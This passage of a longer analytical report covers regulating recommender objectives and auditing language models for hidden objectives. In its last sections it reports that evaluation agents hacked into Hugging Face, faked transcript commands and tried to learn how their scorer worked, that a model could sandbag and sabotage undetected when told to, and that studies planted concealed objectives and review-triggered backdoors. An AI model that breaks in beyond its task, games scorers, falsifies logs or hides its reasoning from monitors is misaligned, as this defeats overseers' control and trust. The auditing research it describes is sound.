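Suppose a regulator must decide whether to order retraining when m could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. Retraining would remove 10 to 40 percentage points of bait. The regulator judges the cost of retraining to be equivalent to 20 points, so the net benefit is between −10 and 20 points.

| Decision | Net benefit if m = 0.1 | Net benefit if m = 0.4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
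| Retrain | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A regulator who wants the best worst case leaves the system alone, since retraining could do net harm. A regulator who follows the minimax regret rule orders retraining. Regret is how far a decision falls short of the best one in hindsight, and its largest possible value is 10 points for retraining and 20 for leaving the system alone. A regulator can also put a prior probability on each value of m and choose the decision with the higher average benefit. If all values in the range are equally likely, m averages 0.25 and retraining gains 5 points on average. If the regulator thinks low values are more likely and m averages 0.15, retraining loses 5 points on average. The regulator can't determine which prior is right by collecting more data on the bait share.

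If k is at most 0.2, then m is at least 0.2 and retraining is never worse than doing nothing, so all three approaches allow it. The strength of competition is therefore the most useful thing for the regulator to investigate.

The regulator may not have to make the same decision everywhere. Manski has argued for diversifying when the best policy is uncertain. Under the minimax regret rule, the regulator would order retraining in two-thirds of a large group of similar countries, which limits the largest regret to about 6.7 points. The regulator could then learn m by comparing the countries where it ordered retraining with those where it did not.

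These rules also put the burden of proof on different people. The worst-case rule favours whichever option has a known result. For a feed already in use, that option is to leave it alone, so anyone who wants to retrain it must first narrow the range of possible objectives. For an unreleased system, the option is usually to withhold it, so the developer must rule out the harmful objectives. The minimax regret rule compares the sizes of the possible mistakes and puts the burden on neither side. With a prior, the burden falls on whoever disagrees with it, and that person can't meet it using outcome data that fit every objective in the range.

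Letting a rule abstain doesn't eliminate error unless the rule always abstains. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) considers a safe system and a harmful one that produce the same record before release. A rule based only on that record must treat them alike. Suppose it releases each system with probability p, holds it back with probability q, and abstains with probability r. The rule is wrong with probability p about the harmful system and with probability q about the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, at least one of these is (1 − r)/2 or more. A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time about at least one of the two systems. Abstaining is useful if someone then collects a different kind of evidence, but in the meantime the system is still either released or held back.

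Occasionally one option is better whatever the missing facts are. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms under the selective labels problem, where only accepted borrowers have repayment records. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates. If the existing algorithm falls short of the best available ones under every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair in every case.

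For example, suppose an earlier lender accepted 80% of applicants of each of two types. Among those accepted, 90% of the first type and 20% of the second repaid. Because we don't know whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 72% to 92% for the first type and from 16% to 36% for the second. An algorithm that approves only the second type should switch to approving only the first. If the two types are equally common in each group, the switch doesn't change either group's approval rate.

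This matters in American employment law. An employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact on a protected group must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the procedure is unlawful if the complainant shows that an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. An alternative that is better under every possible set of missing outcomes would be strong evidence, because the employer couldn't argue that those outcomes might reverse the comparison.

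Liu and colleagues are still developing their empirical applications. *Picture the Epsilon* applies its bounds to two real image tools, FaceFusion and InstantID, but only as a retrospective case study. Hartline and colleagues' 2025 pricing audit bounds a seller's regret. These methods bound accuracy, fairness, privacy or lost profit, but none bounds an AI system's objective. An auditor who wanted to bound an objective would be adapting methods that economists developed for firms and people.

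### Whether a wide range is any use

The auditor could give a single figure only by adding an assumption, though a regulator might reasonably complain that "between a sixth and two-thirds of the bait" is no basis for action. The midpoint of the range for m, 0.25, fits the evidence no better than 0.12 does, and a regulator who received only the midpoint would order retraining without knowing that it might do net harm.

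Whether a range is narrow enough to be useful depends on the question. The range from 0.1 to 0.4 is enough to reject a developer's claim that the system gives no weight of its own to bait. It is also enough to justify retraining if the cost is equivalent to less than 10 points of bait, and to reject retraining if the cost is above 40. If the cost is between those figures, the regulator needs either better evidence or a rule for deciding without it. The forecast for the fine is exact even though the auditor can't put any limits on the payoff for hooked users.

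The complaint is sometimes right. If the auditor could defend only the first two assumptions in the table, m could be anything from 0 to 0.6, and the regulator would learn almost nothing about the system from the report. An operator may prefer that result, because under a worst-case rule that favours leaving a running system alone, it can avoid retraining by withholding the data that would narrow the range. A regulator can remove this incentive by assuming the least favourable value in the range until the operator provides the data.

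## Requiring platforms to disclose what their recommenders optimise

Engineers write part of a recommender's objective into its ranking code, and a government can order the company to disclose that part. Regulators therefore don't always have to infer the objective from the recommender's feed.

### How a feed scores a post

The notes that X (2026) published with its ranking code show how this works. When a user opens the For You feed on X, the software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the platform for others the user might like. Filters remove some of these, such as duplicates and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network called Phoenix then uses the user's past activity to predict the probability of 15 actions for each remaining post, including liking it, replying to it and reporting it. The post's score is

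score = Σ weight(a) × P(a)

where the sum runs over the actions a, and P(a) is the predicted probability of action a. Actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post have negative weights.

In August 2026, X released the weights its recommender gives to user actions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. The table applies three of these weights to two imaginary posts.

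| Action | Weight | Probability, calm post | Probability, angry post | Adds to calm post | Adds to angry post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 6% | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 3% | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.005% | −0.002 | −0.012 |
| Score | | | | 0.073 | 0.168 |

The angry post ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, although none of the weights is for anger. If the weight on replies were 1, the calm post would rank higher, with a score of 0.053 against 0.048.

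A large weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect because, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts. Some readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X added a note to the code to explain that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. Predicted reports therefore subtract less than half as much from the average score as predicted likes add.

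The objective also depends on choices outside the weights. The platform has to define what counts as each action, and a bad definition, such as the three-second view counter, changes what the ranker rewards. Filters remove some posts regardless of the weights. After scoring, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower the angry post's score to 0.126. X also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author.

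The training data affect the objective through the predicted probabilities. For example, X counts a user's report of a post in ranking only if the user saw the post in their home feed. Two companies could publish identical weights and still rank posts differently because they trained their networks on different records.

### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has detailed disclosure rules. Article 27 covers online platforms except small ones, while Articles 34, 35 and 40 apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table compares these articles with Chinese and American rules.

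| Rule | What the company must disclose | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | The main parameters of its recommender and the reasons for their relative importance | The public | National regulators and the European Commission |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, and what it is doing to reduce them | Regulators, then the public with redactions | Independent auditors each year, and the Commission |
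| DSA, Article 40 | Data, and explanations of how its algorithms work and how it tests them | Regulators | The regulators who ask |
| DSA, Article 40 | Data needed to study systemic risks | Researchers approved by a national regulator | The researchers |
| China's algorithmic recommendation provisions (2022) | The algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | The public | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |
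| The same provisions, for services that can sway public opinion | The type of algorithm and a self-assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | The same agencies, through inspections |
| Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act (2025) | How it assesses the quality of content and uses this in ranking, and its large product experiments | The public | The state's attorney general |

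Article 27 requires an explanation "in plain and intelligible language", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This doesn't extend to every parameter, as Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* points out, and a company can comply without publishing any weights.

Article 40 goes further by letting researchers request data that isn't public. Under a delegated act that has applied since October 2025, a national regulator vets applicants and sends the company a request. The act's examples of such data include the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. An auditor could use these results to see how a feed changed when the company changed one weight.

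China's provisions also restrict the objective by banning algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, but the maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan. Most American state laws on feeds restrict what platforms can show children, so Minnesota's is unusual in requiring companies to explain how they rank content.

### Enforcement in Europe

By early December 2026, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*, the European Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of DSA breaches and fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. X's fine concerned its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, not its ranking. According to Punto Informatico's *X spiega come funziona la visibilità dei post* (2026), the Commission has also been investigating since early 2025 whether X manipulated its algorithm to promote certain topics.

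The cases that deal most directly with recommenders are still preliminary. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) listed TikTok's personalised recommender among its addictive features. The Commission has made a similar preliminary finding against Meta's Instagram and Facebook. In November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* addressed the "rabbit holes" that the feed can create by showing people more and more of what they have already watched, including clips about sadness or body image. Its findings concern both risk assessment and mitigation.

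To act, the Commission therefore only has to show that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly or to do enough about it, not that its system has a harmful objective. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

Regulators still need to know the cause to choose a remedy. According to the Los Angeles Times article *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to the preferences users state explicitly. Removing viewing time might achieve little on its own. If viewing time and likes each made up half of every clip's score, dropping viewing time would halve all the scores and leave the order unchanged. The effect depends on how much predicted viewing time overlaps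 with the other predictions. TikTok, or a regulator with access to its data, could check this before the Commission orders the change.

### What X published and what it withheld

Twitter first published its ranking code, including the weights, in March 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported at the time that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered was worth 75. Outsiders could also see that the formula penalised posts likely to draw negative feedback. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already updated the file once.

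X released code for its new system in January 2026 but withheld the weights "for security reasons". It also withheld the trained model and information about its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release a "redacted" version in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and said nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, couldn't reproduce the feed without the trained model.

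Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the 2023 version scored posts by their actual likes and shares, but the formula that CSMaP quotes already used predicted probabilities. The bigger change was in how X makes those predictions. X says it has removed every hand-designed feature and that the network now learns what is relevant from users' past activity. Thickstun worries that this moves decisions into a network that even X's engineers can't fully understand, so the same list of weights now explains less of the ranking.

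In May, X added a small trained model that lets outsiders run the process from start to finish. The August release included the live weights, the filters and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix. It showed that a reply was worth 5 reposts, down from 27 in 2023. The drop doesn't prove that X cares less about replies, because the weights also compensate for how common each action is, and the predictions come from a different model.

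X still kept some parts private. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its sister company's language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the release, also lists as missing the trained version of Phoenix, the advertising auction and several cut-offs whose values X had replaced with 9.99.

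### Whether the code matches the feed

Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X reported a narrower check in August. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) says researchers with early access had trained and run Phoenix independently. Their tests showed that the code works, but not that X's servers use it with the published weights.

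Researchers can collect real feeds without X's help. In 2024, a study described in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* used a browser extension to collect feeds from 715 American users. But even a large collection of feeds couldn't show that the published weights are false. Without the trained model, nobody outside X knows the predicted probabilities, and almost any order of posts is consistent with the weights for some set of probabilities. If the calm post appeared above the angry one, for instance, Phoenix might have predicted fewer replies to the angry one. A feed ranked with secret weights could therefore be observationally equivalent to one ranked with the published weights.

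Fixed rules are easier to test. The August code removes posts more than 48 hours old, so a three-day-old post in someone's For You feed would be evidence that the running system differs from that code. To test the weights, a regulator could use Article 40 to request the logged probabilities and scores for a random sample of posts, then recalculate the scores. The regulator would also need to confirm that the logs came from feeds that users saw.

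### What the weights can't settle

Even if the code and the feed match exactly, the weights don't determine how much of an outcome comes from users. The angry post in the table wins because the weight on replies is 5 and because this user is likely to reply. If the chance of a reply fell from 3% to 0.5%, the angry post's score would fall to 0.043 and the calm post would win. A large enough cut to the reply weight would also reverse the order, so it makes little sense to divide the angry post's lead into a share caused by X and a share caused by the user. An auditor with the trained model can instead calculate how a new weight would change the feed. That forecast will become less reliable as users and authors adapt and X retrains Phoenix on their new behaviour.

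The weights also don't reveal why the company chose them. In the earlier feed example, an operator that promotes bait partly to keep users from leaving for a rival gives it a total boost of m + k. Its code might show that total as 0.5, but not how much of it is due to competition. Article 27 does require platforms to give reasons for each parameter's relative importance, but a company could truthfully say that replies indicate interest without mentioning its rivals. Internal documents and past experiments are better evidence. If the company raised the weight on replies just after a rival launched, and its staff discussed the rival when making the change, competition probably played a part.

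Disclosure helps more with the question of patience but doesn't fully answer it. X's formula scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to that post, so the ranker doesn't plan how to change the user over several posts. But a company could choose its weights by testing which ones bring people back over the following months. The ranker would then serve a long-term objective even though the formula has no term for the future.

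A factor can also influence results without appearing in the code. Punto Informatico found no label for political content among those that can limit a post's visibility on X. This is evidence against one way of suppressing political posts, but Phoenix could still predict fewer likes for one side's posts and rank them lower. The bail algorithm described earlier produced a racial gap without any data on race.

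### Objections to disclosure

X's main reason for secrecy has been that people would use the information to manipulate the feed. Under the published weights, raising the chance that a reader copies a post's link from 0.1% to 0.5% would add 0.08 to the post's score, more than the calm post's entire score. Authors therefore have a reason to beg readers to copy links. But secrecy doesn't stop people from trying to game a feed. After the January release, which contained no weights, users posted long threads of advice on how to go viral, and one had over 350,000 views. Some manipulation also fails even when the formula is public. For example, X ignores reports from people who didn't see the post in their home feed, so groups that open a post from a shared link and report it en masse shouldn't affect its ranking.

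The case for secrecy is stronger for spam filters, since a spammer who can privately test posts against the filter will eventually find one that passes. X's decision in August to publish the weights but withhold its rule-violation systems therefore seems reasonable. The decision also weakens X's security argument for withholding the weights in January.

Companies can object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Article 40 lets a company ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if it would expose confidential information, but the company must suggest another way to provide the data. The regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment instead of taking copies. A few dozen weights are much less useful to a competitor than the trained model and the records behind it. The risk to trade secrets justifies limiting who sees the model, but it doesn't justify hiding the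 model from regulators.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for public disclosure. "We give more weight to replies than to likes" would be true whether the weight on replies was 1 or 5, but those two weights rank the two posts in the table in opposite orders. A regulator could instead ask for numbers, or for the answer to a specific question, such as how much the amount of angry content users see would fall if the company halved the weight on replies.

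Publishing code brings in people a regulator would never hire, and they can correct one another's mistakes, as they did with the claim about 468 likes. But a company can't publish its users' viewing histories, and much of the evidence about causes is in those records. Regulators can demand the records along with internal documents. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that such oversight is essential for understanding the combined risks of recommenders. But regulators have limited staff, and the public has to trust their conclusions.

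Vetted researchers can examine private data without working for the company or the regulator. Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that their work adds a check on companies' risk assessments and gives auditors material they can use. The researchers still depend on companies to hand over the data. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding* reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access even to public data, which is much less sensitive than the logs an auditor would need.

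## Checking a language model's stated objective against the model

X could publish its ranking weights because engineers had written them down. A language model instead consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs score well, and no single number is a weight on honesty or flattery. A developer could publish all of these numbers and its training code without telling outsiders what the model pursues.

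People use "the model's objective" to mean three things. The specification is the developer's statement of how the model should behave. The training signal is the score the model is trained to increase, which may come from human raters, a reward model or automatic tests. The learned disposition, which is what an auditor wants to know, is what the trained model's choices tend to bring about.

The reward used to train a model can differ from the model's written specification. Suppose the specification requires the model to admit when it is unsure, but the reward model gives 0.8 to a confident right answer, 0.6 to an admission of doubt and 0.5 to a confident wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 + 0.3p for answering confidently, which is more than 0.6 whenever p is above one third. Training therefore rewards some guesses more than the admissions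 of doubt that the specification requires.

The model's disposition can then differ from the training signal. If the model had a better than one-in-three chance of answering every training question correctly, it might have learned to guess when the odds are good enough, or to sound confident whatever the odds. Both dispositions earn the same reward in training, as reaching the coin and running to the right do in CoinRun. They lead to different behavior only on harder questions, where a model with the first disposition says it is unsure while one with the second still answers confidently.

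### When the training signal is right

A system can serve its developer's aim badly even when the training signal matches that aim exactly. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) considers a hospital that regards a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to penalise missed cases 99 times as heavily when training the program that reads the X-rays. Another is to train it with equal penalties and adjust its predictions afterwards.

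They compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and on CIFAR, a standard set of small photographs. The table shows the average loss over five training runs for three of the classes they emphasised. The loss in both columns weights errors on the emphasised class at 99 to 1, so a lower figure is better by the hospital's standard.

| Emphasised class | Weighted training | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
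|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The penalties affect both what the program reports and how much it gains from learning to tell images apart. With equal weights, the best report for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 10%, and for one with a 50% chance it is 50%. With weights of 99 to 1, the best reports are 92% (9.9/10.8) and 99%. These differ by only seven points, so training provides little incentive to learn to distinguish the two X-rays.

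The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. Adjusting afterwards raised the classification score for pneumonia from 0.292 to 0.309, but made no difference on average for two of the other three conditions. Weighted training also beat training with equal penalties and no later adjustment. The paper is not peer-reviewed. Its programs classify images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

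Autor and colleagues call this misalignment, even though the weighted program pursues the objective the hospital wants. The program has learned less, which Armstrong and Mindermann would count as a fault in the planner. An auditor who knew the training signal exactly could still misjudge how well the program serves it.

### What developers disclose

Among the main disclosure rules, the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering training objectives. Its Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risk.

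| Disclosure | What it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Training methods and the intended objective | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| AI Act, training summary | The content used for training | The public |
| SB 53, safety framework and reports on new models | How large developers manage catastrophic risks, and each model's intended uses | The public |
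| Model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | How the model should behave | The public |
| System cards | Tests of the finished model and some account of its training | The public |

The public therefore learns a lot about specifications and very little about training signals. Even the AI Act's documentation could be true but uninformative. A statement such as "The model is designed to optimise for helpfulness as judged by raters" would leave out the 0.5 for a confident wrong answer, which is the number that matters in the example above.

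System cards and their summaries have the same gap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't say what the graders reward. It gives more evidence about behaviour. In a simulation using over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful outcome data, but a lower rate of misbehaviour is consistent with many objectives.

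### Hiding an objective for auditors to find

Researchers have planted objectives in models and asked others to find them, to test whether auditors can do better by examining a model directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

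Four teams investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They also got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to conceal the objective had less effect. Because all three had the training data, including the invented documents, the result doesn't show whether they would have succeeded with the weights alone.

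This task has been harder for automated auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same puzzle to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved it in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour by two methods, training on example conversations or on documents describing it, and combined each method with two kinds of training against confessing, which gave 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the planted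 behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many opening fragments, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on average on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Some produced evidence that the agent couldn't interpret, and others gave it false leads. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

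These rates probably overstate how well a real auditor would do. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right, and it knew there was something to find. A real auditor has to decide which guess to believe, and the model may have no hidden objective. A blind test by Anthropic is more realistic in this respect. It mixes three planted saboteurs with two ordinary models, and a human auditor, helped by an automated agent, has to say which are which, so the auditor can wrongly accuse an ordinary model. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did.

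### What planted objectives leave out

The best AuditBench tool helped most with models trained on documents, where it found the planted behaviour in over 80% of runs. Those models had learned from text that described their own behaviour, so asking them to continue raw text was a good way to recover it. No such text would exist for an objective that emerged by accident from a flawed reward. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally.

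Planting an objective can also damage the model and make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retested 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. The models' scores for general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and one could answer "yes" or "no" but no longer give a reason. Across 19 models from another collection, a tool that translates internal activity into words recovered more of the planted behaviour from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). An audit's success rate on planted objectives may therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on real ones, depending on the planting method.

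Another weakness of conversational audits is that models may recognise that they are being audited. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditing agent real system prompts, tools and code. Its transcripts were judged more realistic than transcripts of real use in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, though a perfect imitation would be chosen in half.

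An auditor can also learn from how a model responds to further training. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved (for instance, by leaving out obvious risks) only when its instructions said nobody would review its answers, and the other never did. Ten ways of tricking the models into revealing the behaviour worked about equally often on both, so the two looked the same to an auditor who didn't know the trigger.

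Kane and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, updating only 5% of their parameters. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour came to show it more strongly. When they updated too many parameters, both models learned the behaviour and the difference disappeared.

With this method, the auditor still has to guess the behaviour but not its trigger. The method also seemed to work on a natural case, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the adjustable parameters in use, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for this behaviour, and 0% for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. That comparison is weaker evidence than the pairs, because fake code output looks much like an ordinary answer about code and a model might learn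 it quickly without any prior tendency.

Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. It distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, but the team had chosen models that showed their planted behaviour clearly, so the method may work less well on fainter behaviour.

### One break-in, two motives

An incident in July 2026 shows what we can learn from a model's own records beyond what we can learn from the outcome. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Around 700 agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They might have been looking for the answers to their tasks or for information about how the automated scorer worked. Either aim would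 lead them to break in and search private data, so the break-in alone couldn't show which aim they had.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

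The best evidence is that the agents had little need to steal flags, because within hours of setting up an unauthorised message board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no legitimate solution to steal. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained through a different flaw, so they still needed a way past that check, and details of the scorer would help.

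METR also had an AI model tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. According to the tags, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. These figures are less reliable than the argument from the flags, because METR didn't have time to check the tags carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

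The check that worried the agents didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent got it, so agents with the same aim and accurate beliefs could have submitted their flags and passed. Someone who saw only the attack and assumed that the agents knew the rules would have struggled to explain it as an attempt to pass the test. As in the poker example, the choice makes sense only if we know what the agents believed, which we can learn here from the transcripts.

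The agents' instructions, the scoring rule and the agents' aim also differed in this incident. The instructions were to use only the specified flaw, but the scorer rewarded any correct flag. The agents tried to make their work appear to meet a stricter standard that they had inferred from a research paper. METR didn't investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so its findings don't show whether a past training signal had rewarded something similar.

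In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded commands or their results, although METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique. Most of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its account was misleading.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

METR could infer a motive because the agents wrote down so much of their reasoning. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. Few showed any interest in altering their written reasoning, even while working out how to falsify the rest of the transcript.

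Later models may reveal less in their written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI says that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

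Future model designs could make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all.

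Missing reasoning weakens the evidence from a clean transcript more than the evidence from an admission. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a harmful motive, and that a model without one never writes anything incriminating. If a model with the motive reveals it in 90% of transcripts, one clean transcript lowers the probability of the motive from 50% to 9%. If it reveals the motive only half the time, the same transcript lowers the probability only to 33%. An admission would be strong evidence of the motive in either case. The transcripts from July contained many admissions, so missing reasoning is less of a problem for METR's conclusion than for a future audit that clears a model because its reasoning looks innocent.
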